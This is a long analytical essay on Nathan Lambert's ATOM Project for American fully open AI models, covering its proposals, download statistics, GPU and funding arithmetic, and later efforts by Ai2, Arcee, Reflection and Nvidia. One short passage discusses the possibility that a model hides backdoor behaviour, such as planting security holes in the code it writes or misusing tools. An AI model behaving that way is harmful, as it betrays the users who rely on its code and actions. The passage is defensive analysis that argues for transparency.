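# The ATOM Project's proposal for an American lab that trains fully open frontier models

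## July 2025: the call for a fully open American model at DeepSeek's scale

The ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, is a campaign for the United States to build leading AI models that anyone can download, study and rebuild. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert launched it on 4 August 2025 with a memo in his newsletter Interconnects, *Towards American Truly Open Models*. He called it a "community movement" and said he was neither raising money nor starting an organisation. He asked that the country maintain at least one lab for open models, with 10,000 or more leading AI chips.

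Lambert has a doctorate from Berkeley and worked at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, before he joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, in October 2023. In *Farewell Ai2*, his 2026 departure note, he described the Olmo family of language models as his priority there. Ai2 publishes everything it uses to build Olmo, which few developers do. Lambert was therefore calling for more of the kind of work he did himself, so he knew it unusually well and had a personal interest in how people responded.

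Lambert had first made the case a month earlier, over the Fourth of July weekend, in an essay called *The American DeepSeek Project*. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose R1 model, free to download, had startled the American industry that January. Lambert said it had released the first permissively licensed open model at the frontier since ChatGPT. But Tim Fist, testifying to Congress in 2025, put DeepSeek's most impressive work about eight months behind the state of the art.

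### What "fully open" adds

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer feeds it text and has computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model predicts text well. Training runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. A large model needs thousands of GPUs with connections fast enough for all of them to work on it together, and such a group is called a cluster. Calculating capacity is called "compute" and is usually counted in Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

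Bigger models can learn more, but they cost more to train and run. A mixture of experts (MoE) reduces that cost by using only part of the model at a time. The designer splits much of the model into blocks, called experts, and adds a small component that picks a few of them for each piece of text. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of who uses open models, DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, or about one in eighteen. The amount of calculation depends mainly on the 37 billion in use, but the model needs enough memory for all 671 billion.

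DeepSeek V3, the model on which R1 builds, and Meta's Llama are open-weight models. Anyone can download their finished parameters, run them, and fine-tune them (train them further for a particular job), but neither company releases the training data. Olmo is fully open. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Ai2 released Olmo 3's training data, training process and intermediate checkpoints along with its weights. In an October 2026 Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert made the same distinction but described openness as a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their data.

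China's DeepSeek has a less restrictive licence than Meta's Llama. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets people modify and sell the model freely, while Meta attaches conditions to Llama, such as requiring any derivative to have "Llama" in its name.

### A target in size, with a lag built in

Lambert's goal was a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek V3 and R1 within two years, by July 2027. The release would include the data, the training code, the logs and a record of the decisions along the way.

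He chose scale over performance deliberately. The models that people actually use had not been growing much, he wrote, so V3's size was a fair mark of a serious model and would stay one for a while. Training methods, meanwhile, keep improving, and a model of that size built two years later ought to be far better than V3. He also expected the meaning of "frontier" to shift, away from scores on the established tests and towards agents, systems that call on models many times to carry out a task. A parameter count at least stays put. (The essay is not quite consistent here: in one place Lambert promises the "scale and performance" of the frontier models of mid-2025.)

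Lambert wanted fully open models to have 2025-level capabilities by 2027, but he did not promise that they would match the frontier of 2027. By his estimate, the best fully open models of July 2025 were just catching up with the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Fully open models were therefore a little over two years behind, and if the project went to plan they would still be about two years behind in 2027. This fits with Lambert's view, according to Turing Post, which interviewed him, that open models will never catch up with closed ones.

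Lambert thought a model would be worth having even if its abilities were two years out of date, because that level was enough for people to adapt the model to their own tasks and build companies on it. He also thought the chance would pass once developers had settled on other tools. I see no problem with this argument for research, since a scientist who wants to know how training data shapes a model needs the data more than the last few points of performance. The argument is less convincing for products, because a company choosing a model in 2027 can also pick from the open-weight models of 2027.

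He estimated that it would cost $100 million to $500 million over two years. In a footnote, he added that most of this was "definitely compute costs", but he didn't specify the number of chips, the number of training runs, or salaries. The high end is five times the low end, so the range indicates only the rough scale of the cost.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered the same month. He thought the challenge was feasible because the cost of training could fall sharply. When a Stanford competition called DawnBench opened in November 2017, its baseline for training a standard image-recognition model to 93% accuracy was ten and a half days on eight GPUs, at a cost of $1,100. By the following April, entrants had cut the time to half an hour on a single core of Google's own AI chip, nearly 500 times faster. The same factor would reduce the $6 million that Recht took as the cost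 of training DeepSeek to less than $20,000, which a research grant could cover.

The arithmetic is correct, but DawnBench is a loose analogy. Its entrants had a public dataset, a published design and a fixed score to reach. DeepSeek was already famous for its low costs, so there was presumably less waste to cut. Cheaper copies also come after someone has paid for the original, and Recht accepted that the first fully open model would need a large collaboration or an industrial benefactor, which is close to what Lambert was asking for.

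I think his other point, that openness about data is hard even with plenty of money, has aged better. Academics had withdrawn or cut back well-known datasets, such as Tiny Images, after critics found offensive material in them. Companies, meanwhile, kept training in private on whatever they liked, and Recht mentioned Meta's use of LibGen, a library of pirated books. A fully open lab has to disclose all its training data, including to people who may object or sue, and Lambert's estimate doesn't account for that.

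### Why not use the Chinese models?

Lambert wanted American or Western models and tools to be the default base for AI research again, and he wanted to avoid a future in which every cutting-edge product has to be built on a closed commercial model. Chinese labs were already giving away an alternative to the closed models, so much of his case depends on whether people can rely on it. Some of his reasons for doubting that they can are stronger than others.

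He wrote that there will never be proof that a Chinese model cannot leave security holes in the code it writes or misuse the software tools it controls. He added that such behaviour was very unlikely in the near future, and he gave no example of it. Nobody can prove this of an American open-weight model either, because no one can yet read a model's parameters well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. Publishing the training data and code would at least let outsiders look for planted examples, which is a good argument for full openness at both American and Chinese labs.

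He also expected Chinese models to be less accountable because of "inevitable ties to the Chinese Government". He had written earlier in 2025, in *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI*, that Chinese AI companies had no clear links to the government when R1 came out, and that DeepSeek's chief executive met Premier Li Qiang afterwards. The meeting shows that the state had taken an interest, but it is weak evidence that the state controls what goes into a model. His claim that such ties are inevitable is a prediction.

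The legal argument is stronger. Lambert wrote that Chinese companies will not engage as fully with American law on questions such as fair use of copyrighted text or non-consensual deepfakes. It is much easier to take Meta or Ai2 to an American court than DeepSeek. His remaining worry was that limits on China's access to chips would push its labs to support a rival software ecosystem, at the expense of Western companies. That concern is reasonable, but it is about industrial advantage and has little to do with whether a given model is safe to run. He doubted that fine-tuning could fix many of these problems, and pointed to R1-1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity had retrained.

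American businesses are adopting Chinese open models despite concerns about depending on them. In January 2026, Lambert reported in *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that the coding company Cursor had built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese one. By August, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that such models were becoming more popular with American firms. Yet in December, in Interconnects' *Podcast #21*, Lambert relayed a remark by Amazon's chief executive that customers want a good open model and worry about long-term dependence on China. Dependence describes the problem better than backdoors do. A company that builds on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese firm Alibaba, needs Alibaba to keep releasing new versions for free, whether or not it trusts the code they write.

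### Had America lost its lead?

The campaign's premise was that the United States had lost its lead in open models. Lambert's evidence in the ATOM memo was fairly clear on quality. In August 2025 Chinese labs had made all of the top ten open models on LMArena, which ranks models by blind votes from users, and the top three on the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that combines many benchmarks. The two countries were about level on adoption, with around 300 million downloads each from Hugging Face, but the Chinese figure was growing faster. Fine-tuning had also shifted toward Chinese models. More than 40% of new fine-tuned versions each month were based on Qwen, while Llama's share had dropped from nearly half in the autumn of 2024 to 15%.

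Those download totals covered six developers: Meta, Google and Microsoft for the United States, Alibaba and DeepSeek for China, and Mistral for Europe. For the 2026 report, Lambert and Brand covered about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025, days before the memo appeared. By March 2026 they counted 1.15 billion downloads for Chinese models and 723 million for American ones. In February 2026, 70% of new derivative models were built from Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the Chinese share of the text that open models processed had risen from 2.8% to 72.7% in fourteen months.

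The direction is hard to dispute, but the size of the lead depends heavily on how downloads are counted. Hugging Face counts any web request to a model's files as a download, so an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds one each time. Lambert calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but the best available. Lambert and Brand also filtered out abnormal spikes up to July 2025 but added unfiltered figures from August on, so some of the later acceleration may come from the change of method, though the change applies to both countries.

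In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) applied stricter rules to Hugging Face's internal records. They counted one download per user per day, included every type of model, and excluded downloads of models more than a year old, which they attributed largely to outdated software. Among models from the year to August 2025, China narrowly led the United States, with 17.1% of downloads to 15.8%. A ranking from the same project, which The Decoder reproduced in *China wins the open model race*, shows a wider lead of 44.2% to 27.9%. That ranking evidently includes repeat downloads, since it lists 2.7 billion for China alone, while the study counted 2.2 billion for all countries together. Over the whole period since 2020, the United States is still far ahead on the stricter count, 27.5% to 6.3%, largely because of older models that classify text and images, which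 Lambert and Brand leave out.

The two teams also disagree about OpenRouter's figures, which Lambert and Brand treat as confirmation of the trend. Longpre and colleagues considered but rejected them because OpenRouter's user base and selection of models are limited and it favours models that are hard to get elsewhere.

Total downloads are the wrong measure for the July essay because Lambert was proposing to build a large model, and about three-quarters of the downloads that he and Brand track go to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Six small Qwen models were downloaded 32.9 million times in February 2026, as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese labs combined. America looked much more competitive among large models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as the next model in its size class. Above 250 billion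 parameters, DeepSeek-R1 led with 24.8 million, but Meta's largest Llama had 20.6 million, two years after its release.

Download counts also don't measure use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy. The counts don't record companies whose lawyers forbid Chinese models, and Lambert said on the *Interconnects* podcast in 2025 that people "vastly underestimate" how many firms cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek.

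American models still trail in newer download figures. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model*, a summary of Hugging Face's August 2026 report by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, gives Qwen about 2.05 billion downloads in 2026, Google 418 million and Meta 227 million. The gap in quality has narrowed lately. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, which Lambert judged the best American open-weight model in a while. It scored about 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored in the low 40s.

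All of these counts treat a model as open if its weights are available, so they are much more relevant to the "American" part of the project's name than to the "truly open" part. Openness itself has declined steeply, and the decline isn't specific to any country. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Ai2, the American lab closest to what Lambert had in mind, had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, less than a tenth of Qwen's downloads in February alone.

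## August 2025: the lab the memo asks for, its cost and who should pay

The memo of 4 August describes the lab that would build the model proposed in the July essay. The version published on Interconnects recommends that America maintain at least one lab for open models with "10,000+ leading-edge GPUs". The lab would train a mixture-of-experts model with between 200 billion and more than 600 billion parameters, which Lambert took to be the size of the open models that came closest to the best closed ones in 2025. It would also train a family of smaller models, some small enough for a phone, since only the hardest tasks need the largest model. Lambert estimated that such work usually takes a team of fifty to a few hundred people.

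Lambert wanted frontier models within six to twelve months. In the July essay he had allowed two years, and in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, written on 23 July, he still allowed about eighteen months. The target also rose. Under the July essay, a model with 2025's abilities would have been enough in 2027, but the memo calls for "the best models in the world". It gives no schedule showing how a lab could manage this. A new organisation might need six months just to hire people and sign contracts for chips. An existing team could move faster, and that seems to be what Lambert had in mind. According to TBPN Digest's *America needs its own DeepSeek* (2025), a summary of an interview from that July, he preferred sending more compute to institutions such as Ai2 over founding new ones.

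The memo requires less openness than the July essay did. It describes the "best outcome" as a lab releasing its training data, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), base models and training code, all under permissive licences. But it sets no minimum, and the recommendation itself mentions only "open models", so a lab that published only weights could meet it. Lambert evidently still cared about the difference. Price (2025), in *Nathan Lambert’s ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*, excerpts an interview in which he told The New Stack that "not all 'open' models are created equally".

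### What changed, and what was never there

By December 2025 The ATOM Project's website asked for "multiple labs", where the memo had asked for "at least one lab". The change was partly one of emphasis, since the body of the memo already called for several clusters and several centres, but it at least doubled the minimum request to funders. Lambert argued that a second lab is insurance if the first one fails, and that separate groups can learn from each other while each stays small enough to move quickly.

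The lower bound on model size also fell, from 200 billion parameters to 100 billion. This is probably because OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out the day after the memo, was too small for the original range.

In November 2025 the project added a list of American developers to the site, which fits poorly with the older text. The memo had compared Meta to a solo athlete running against a team of five Chinese labs. The new list names thirteen active American developers, and the project now says the two countries have a comparable number of labs releasing good models, with about twenty in China. It says the problem is that many of the American labs release smaller models under more restrictive licences. That is a better diagnosis than the memo's comparison, and it makes the size of each lab's cluster more important than the number of labs. Of the thirteen, the site describes only Ai2, Hugging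 Face and Stanford's Marin project as fully open, and the models it names from them have between 3 billion and about 32 billion parameters.

Neither version has a budget. The only training cost in the memo is the $5 million often quoted for DeepSeek V3, a figure Lambert rejects. He names no host or funder for the lab and doesn't say whether it would be a company, a charity or a government institute. That is natural for a campaign that wasn't raising money, but it leaves open who would own the cluster and be liable for the training data. He was aware of the legal problem. Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*, which quotes a Washington Post article at length, reports his view that earlier open projects such as Bloom and Pythia accepted more legal risk for the sake of science but had too little money.

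The project did have signatures. Lambert told The New Stack that he was targeting key people in machine learning and had never sought broad public support. Slashdot lists the investor Bill Gurley, Hugging Face's chief executive Clement Delangue, Nvidia's Oleksii Kuchaiev and, more surprisingly, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. The project's website also lists Percy Liang of Stanford, Ai2's chief executive Ali Farhadi, and Soumith Chintala, who co-founded PyTorch, the software that most researchers use to train models. The signatures show that well-informed people thought the problem was real, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed remedy, since signing committed nobody to pay for anything and several signatories work for organisations that would gain from more money for open models.

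### Why 10,000 GPUs?

The memo explains the figure in one sentence, saying that 10,000 GPUs let a lab iterate quickly during a large training run. The website later added "We estimate" before the figure, which is fair because neither version shows a calculation. Readers can check the figure against DeepSeek's published numbers.

In its technical report on V3, from December 2024, DeepSeek said that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so the run lasted about 57 days. On 10,000 similar chips:

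2,788,000 GPU-hours ÷ 10,000 GPUs ≈ 279 hours, or a little under 12 days

This is slightly optimistic, because GPUs spend more time waiting for one another as a cluster grows. Still, 10,000 GPUs supply 87.6 million GPU-hours in a year, and a final training run like V3's would use about 3% of them.

Most of the rest would go on experiments. Developers try out data mixtures and model designs on small models and discard most of them, because a bad choice in the final run wastes weeks of the whole cluster's time. Some would also go on reinforcement learning after the main training, in which the model attempts maths or coding problems many times and the developer rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. According to the memo, this area of research is attracting the most excitement.

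Training the smaller models could also take a lot of computation. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, while an ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters. If the family had dense models of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, each trained on as much text as V3, they would use 53 billion parameters in total, and training them would take about 1.4 times as much computation as training V3.

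So 10,000 GPUs is a believable size for a well-equipped lab, but less convincing as the "entry point" the memo calls it. A lab with 3,000 GPUs could train a model like V3 in about 39 days, leaving nearly nine-tenths of the year for other work. The case for the larger cluster depends on how much faster a lab learns by running several big experiments at once, and on whether its rivals' models keep growing. Lambert had argued in July that model sizes were fairly stable, which if anything favors the smaller cluster.

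DeepSeek used the same GPU-hours to calculate the $5 million figure, multiplying 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. Its report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries. The figure also depends on a developer being able to rent 2,048 GPUs for only 57 days. In his July post on the White House plan, Lambert noted that a startup or research lab wanting 1,000 GPUs often has to sign for two or three years to get a low price. Renting DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs for two years at $2 an hour would cost about $72 million, thirteen times DeepSeek's figure.

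### What the lab would cost

Lambert told the Washington Post that access to 10,000 state-of-the-art GPUs would cost at least $100 million. He was right to say "at least", because at $2 per GPU-hour that sum would rent them for only 5,000 hours, or about seven months. A full year would cost about $175 million.

Two dollars per GPU-hour was a reasonable price in 2025, but prices have since risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, even though Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022 and computer hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages. It also reported that providers had no GPUs of any type left to rent on demand. Prices had risen further by autumn, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price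 Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The figures below multiply each price by 87.6 million GPU-hours.

| Price measure | Per GPU-hour | 10,000 GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $149 million |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $206 million |
| H100, completed rentals, mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $240 million |
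| H100, median advertised rate, mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $309 million |
| H100, implied price, 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $258 million |
| B200, implied price, 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $9.52 | $834 million |

The rows measure different things, and a lab renting 10,000 GPUs would negotiate its own terms. The November prices deserve the most caution because EconoTimes doesn't explain how they were derived. The same reading also puts the H200 at $6.88, more than twice the price of the H100, although the H200 is essentially the same processor with more and faster memory. But the completed rentals in October show the same trend as the contract prices, so it is fairly safe to say that the lab's rent had risen by half or more since the autumn of 2025.

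The last row points to an ambiguity in the memo, which asks for "leading-edge" GPUs in one place and "H100 level" GPUs in another. By August 2025 Nvidia was selling the B200, which does a little over twice as many calculations per second as the H100. If the lab needs the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, it could use about 4,400 B200s, which would rent for roughly $370 million a year at the November price. If it needs 10,000 leading-edge GPUs, one year's rent exceeds the top of Lambert's July estimate for the whole two-year project.

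Buying the chips could be cheaper in the long run. If an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of servers and networking, and space and electricity for the whole cluster cost $25 million a year, the lab would pay $400 million at the start. It would then save $150 million a year compared with renting at $2 an hour, and break even after about two years and eight months. At $2.95 an hour, that would fall to about twenty-one months. These estimates exclude interest and the chips' resale value. Renting suits a lab with a two-year grant, but the memo's call for America to "maintain" a lab suggests a longer-lived one, for which buying makes more sense.

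Salaries are a smaller cost, at least at nonprofit rates. Assuming 100 people at $500,000 each, including benefits and overheads, they would total $50 million a year. Leading AI companies pay their best researchers far more than that, so the estimate depends on people accepting less to work on open models.

Two years of rent at $2 per GPU per hour plus two years of salaries then come to $450 million, near the top of the July range of $100 million to $500 million. Compute makes up 78% of the total, consistent with Lambert's remark that it would take most of the money. At the same rate, $100 million would rent about 2,850 GPUs for two years and leave nothing for staff. At the November 2026 price for H100s, the two-year total is about $617 million. These figures are for one lab, while the website now asks for several.

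### Who should pay?

The memo says that private companies, philanthropic institutions and government agencies should all contribute. The website, in a passage that Price quotes, adds "potentially new public-private partnership models", like those that fund other critical national infrastructure. Neither document specifies how much each contributor should pay. Lambert told the Washington Post that much of the difficulty was a coordination problem. A contributor that pays for half a cluster gains little unless others pay for the rest.

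He had thought most about the chipmakers. TBPN Digest reports that he saw Nvidia and AMD as the natural private funders, because the popularity of Qwen could draw researchers toward the hardware and software of Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. Helping to fund American open models would be a cheap way to reduce that risk. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and renting the lab's chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost a little over 0.1% of that. Nvidia could also contribute chips, which cost it much less to make than customers pay for them. His argument is weaker on the threat from Qwen, because developers can run Qwen on Nvidia's chips today. Qwen's popularity harms Nvidia only if Chinese labs move to Huawei and their users follow.

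For most other companies, the incentive is weak. Lambert wrote that America has few open models largely because releasing them brings little business value. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them for almost nothing, including people who would otherwise have paid. Economists call something that everyone can use without using it up a public good, and the standard argument is that governments should pay for such goods because markets supply too little of them. *If open source is to win, it must go public (2025)* calls frontier models "impure public goods" because they are useful only to people who also have compute and energy, which they usually have to buy. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek V3 take up 671 gigabytes, while a standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. A university group that can't get more than one such server gains little from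 a free model of that size.

The memo makes no separate case for philanthropy. Ten days after it appeared, Ai2 (2025) announced a project with joint public and private funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia.

### One big cluster or many small grants

The government was already running a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers across the country access to computing, data and models. The NSF leads it with twelve other federal agencies and 26 outside partners. Lambert told The New Stack that his goals were similar to NAIRR's, and he had written an essay on saving it in November 2024, when its funding was in doubt. But the memo says that such programmes "are not enough to create breakthrough models" and that the money has to be concentrated on a few projects.

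The arithmetic of training supports his argument. If the government divided 10,000 GPUs equally among a hundred universities, each would have 100. Training DeepSeek V3 on 100 GPUs would take more than three years, and the model would be outdated by the time it was finished. The universities couldn't easily pool their shares, because the GPUs in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, and connections between campuses are far slower than those inside a cluster.

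The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, less than two weeks before the memo. The plan said open models were valuable to startups, organisations with sensitive data and academic research, and that the country needed leading open models "founded on American values". Lambert had helped to write Ai2's official comment on the plan and spoken privately with White House staff. He read the plan as a clear call for more investment in open models, and thought the administration understood that researchers need concentrated pools of compute.

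That reading is generous. The plan's main proposal on compute is a better financial market for it, with spot and forward trading as commodities have, so that startups and academics can avoid long contracts. This would help a group that can afford 1,000 GPUs for three months, but it wouldn't give anyone 10,000. The plan would also expand NAIRR's partnerships with technology companies, build it a lean permanent operation, write a new research strategy and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. None of these measures pays for a lab. Lambert acknowledged that the executive branch has few ways to hand out money and that the plan is mostly a signal. He also said the NAIRR measures don't solve the problem of building great open models.

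He also called those smaller allocations "crucial", and the case for them is stronger than the memo makes it. Most academic AI research doesn't involve training a model like V3. The same 10,000 GPUs could give a thousand research groups ten each all year, and according to the memo, progress is fastest when the most people can take part. Small grants also reduce the risk that one wrong design choice wastes a year of the whole cluster.

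Lambert replied, in his post on the White House plan, that without better fully open models, academics could have plenty of compute but only outdated models to study with it. That is a real danger for anyone studying training data, but much other research needs only good weights. The memo cites as a problem that researchers have done most of their reinforcement learning on Qwen, but Qwen did make that research possible, and many of those researchers lack GPUs. The memo doesn't suggest it, but a lab with 10,000 GPUs could lend a tenth of them to outside researchers. That would give a hundred groups ten GPUs each and still leave enough to train a V3 in about 13 days.

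## August 2025 to August 2026: who paid and what the money bought

In the year after the memo, the National Science Foundation, venture investors and Nvidia all put money into American open models, and the Department of Energy offered data and expertise. Together they committed far more than Lambert had asked for, but nobody funded a lab with both 10,000 GPUs and a fully open release, as he had proposed. The developers with the most computing power kept some or all of their training data private. Ai2, which publishes everything, will get about as much over five years as the startup Reflection AI now pays for computing each month.

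### OMAI: $152 million for Ai2

On 14 August 2025, Ai2 announced $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from Nvidia for a five-year project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). The memo came out the same month, almost certainly too late to have prompted an award of this size. The NSF linked the project to the White House's AI Action Plan.

OMAI resembles the memo's proposal in that the government and a chipmaker are jointly paying an existing lab to build fully open models, but it is much smaller. The award averages $30.4 million a year, about 17% of the $175 million a year needed to rent 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each. Ai2 could rent about 1,700 GPUs at that price if it spent the whole award on computing, but the award also supports teams at four universities.

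The cluster came online in May 2026, nearly nine months after the announcement. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes it as a set of Nvidia B300 systems but gives no GPU count. For scale, the whole award would buy 3,800 H100s at $40,000 each, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

Ai2 also estimated that exploratory work, as opposed to the final model, takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. If DeepSeek's final run for V3 was the other 18%, the whole effort would have needed:

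2,788,000 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 15.5 million GPU-hours, or about 1,770 GPUs for a year

At $2 an hour, this would cost $31 million, almost exactly OMAI's yearly funding. The estimate is optimistic because it leaves no money for salaries and assumes that Ai2 could use its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did. Still, it suggests that a lab could train one model of V3's size a year with far fewer than 10,000 GPUs.

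Ai2 has so far used the award for much smaller models. The project page, Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, lists Olmo 3, which came out in November 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 can't have trained it on the new cluster, which started up six months later. According to a summary of its technical report, *Olmo 3*, training took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s and cost $2.75 million. The project page also lists a method dated July 2025, a month before the award, so it is a poor guide to what the money paid for. Ai2 also credits OMAI with supporting Molmo 2 and Olmo Hybrid. Molmo 2's 8-billion-parameter model for images and video beats its 72-billion-parameter predecessor on key tests. Olmo Hybrid in some cases learns as much from about half the data.

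Despite the award, Ai2's chief executive and some of its top researchers left for Microsoft in March 2026, two months before the cluster started up, according to GeekWire. The memo focuses on chips and funding, but a nonprofit lab also has to keep staff whom much richer companies want to hire.

### Arcee: a 400-billion-parameter model for $20 million

Arcee AI, a San Francisco startup with about 30 employees, released Trinity Large in January 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, which puts it in the middle of the memo's size range. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads.

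Arcee said it spent $20 million on four models over six months, including computing, salaries, data and storage. VentureBeat reported that the company had raised just under $50 million in total, so it spent about two-fifths of its capital on the models. Arcee's website, *Building Open Intelligence*, now shows a Fortune headline with a $1 billion valuation for the company.

Lambert wrote on Interconnects that Arcee's team were the people "most eagerly answering my call to action", and that he had become friends with them. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, gave VentureBeat a commercial explanation, saying that Western companies had stopped releasing the models his business adapted for customers and that large organisations couldn't use Chinese ones.

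The final run took 33 days on 2,048 B300s. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, said it would have taken two to three months on the previous generation of chips, which includes the H100. VentureBeat put the B300 at roughly twice the speed, which gives:

2,048 GPUs × 33 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.6 million B300-hours ≈ 3.2 million H100-hours

The cluster was therefore equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, two-fifths of the memo's figure, and the run took only a month. Arcee had already trained two smaller models on 512 GPUs, one for about 30 days and the other for about 45. Fewer than 1,000 H100s running for six months could have provided enough computing power for all three runs.

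This further weakens the memo's claim that 10,000 GPUs are an "entry point". The $20 million is also better evidence than the $5 million quoted for DeepSeek V3, because it includes salaries and the smaller models Arcee built for practice.

Arcee saved money by relying on other labs' experiments, so its budget doesn't show that a leading lab could manage on the same amount. Atkins said the team spent about two months choosing a design from published research, and gave weight to methods that other labs had used. For example, it adopted Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, partly because the Chinese company Moonshot had already used it for its Kimi model. DatologyAI, a specialist company, worked on the training data. Arcee also left out two techniques that can speed up a model's training or use, because it was already trying so many new things and, the company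 wrote, didn't have "infinite retries".

Arcee set out to match the base version of GLM 4.5, a Chinese model that was about six months old when Trinity Large came out. A lab trying to build "the best models in the world", the memo's goal, would have nobody ahead of it to copy, so it would need to run many more experiments of its own. That is the best remaining argument for a large cluster.

Arcee released several versions of Trinity Large under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. One of them, TrueBase, was saved after 10 trillion tokens and before any instruction training, so researchers can use it to study what a model of this size learns from pretraining alone. But Arcee didn't release the training data, so Trinity Large is open-weight rather than fully open.

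### Reflection AI: billions in funding, weights only

Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, has far more money. It raised $2 billion in October 2025, with Nvidia among the investors, and reportedly another $2.5 billion in 2026, according to Turing Post (2026). Its deal for computing on Nvidia's GB300 systems costs $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That is $1.8 billion a year, more than twice the rent for 10,000 B200s even at the high price of November 2026. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

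Reflection announced its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. The company released the weights under Apache 2.0 but kept its complete training data and training pipeline private.

FutureSearch gives Beam, Reflection's first model, about 17.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 46.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. The SpaceX deal probably contributed little to Beam, because the computing capacity became available only in the summer and a large model takes months to train. Even so, Reflection had already raised many times Arcee's total capital, and Beam was still far behind the best Chinese model.

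### Nvidia: the largest budget and a reason to spend it

Nvidia, which Lambert had seen as a natural funder, helped pay for OMAI and builds large open models itself. It released the largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in June 2026. According to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the model has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion at a time and was trained on 20 trillion tokens.

Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used for each token multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so Nemotron 3 Ultra took about twice as much computation. At DeepSeek's efficiency, 10,000 H100s could have trained Nemotron in about 23 days.

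Nvidia released the model before and after its final stages of training, along with training data, the training recipe and the practice environments it used for reinforcement learning. This is much more than Arcee or Reflection published. The release still isn't fully open, because Nvidia keeps some of the data private. The new datasets depend partly on Chinese models. For instance, Nvidia used Alibaba's Qwen to write 5.4 million summaries of American case law.

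Nvidia reported that its model was about as accurate as leading Chinese open models and produced up to 5.9 times their output per second on each GPU. However, it ran its model on its own serving software and the others on a different program, which may account for some of the difference in speed. It took these measurements on its GB200 systems using NVFP4, a compact number format it designed for its recent chips.

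The choice of hardware fits Nvidia's commercial motive. Fortune (2026) pointed out that open-weight models could increase AI use worldwide and so raise sales of Nvidia's chips. That makes Nvidia a more dependable backer than a company that has to make money from the models.

It is unclear how much Nvidia spends on open models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that Nvidia would invest $26 billion in them over five years, citing a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and adding that executives had confirmed the plans to Wired. But according to AI Productivity's *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, the filings apply the sum to multi-year cloud computing agreements, which support "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is a computing service that Nvidia sells to customers.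 The $26 billion is therefore for rented computing, and an unknown part of it goes to open models. By July 2026 the total had reached $29 billion, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*.

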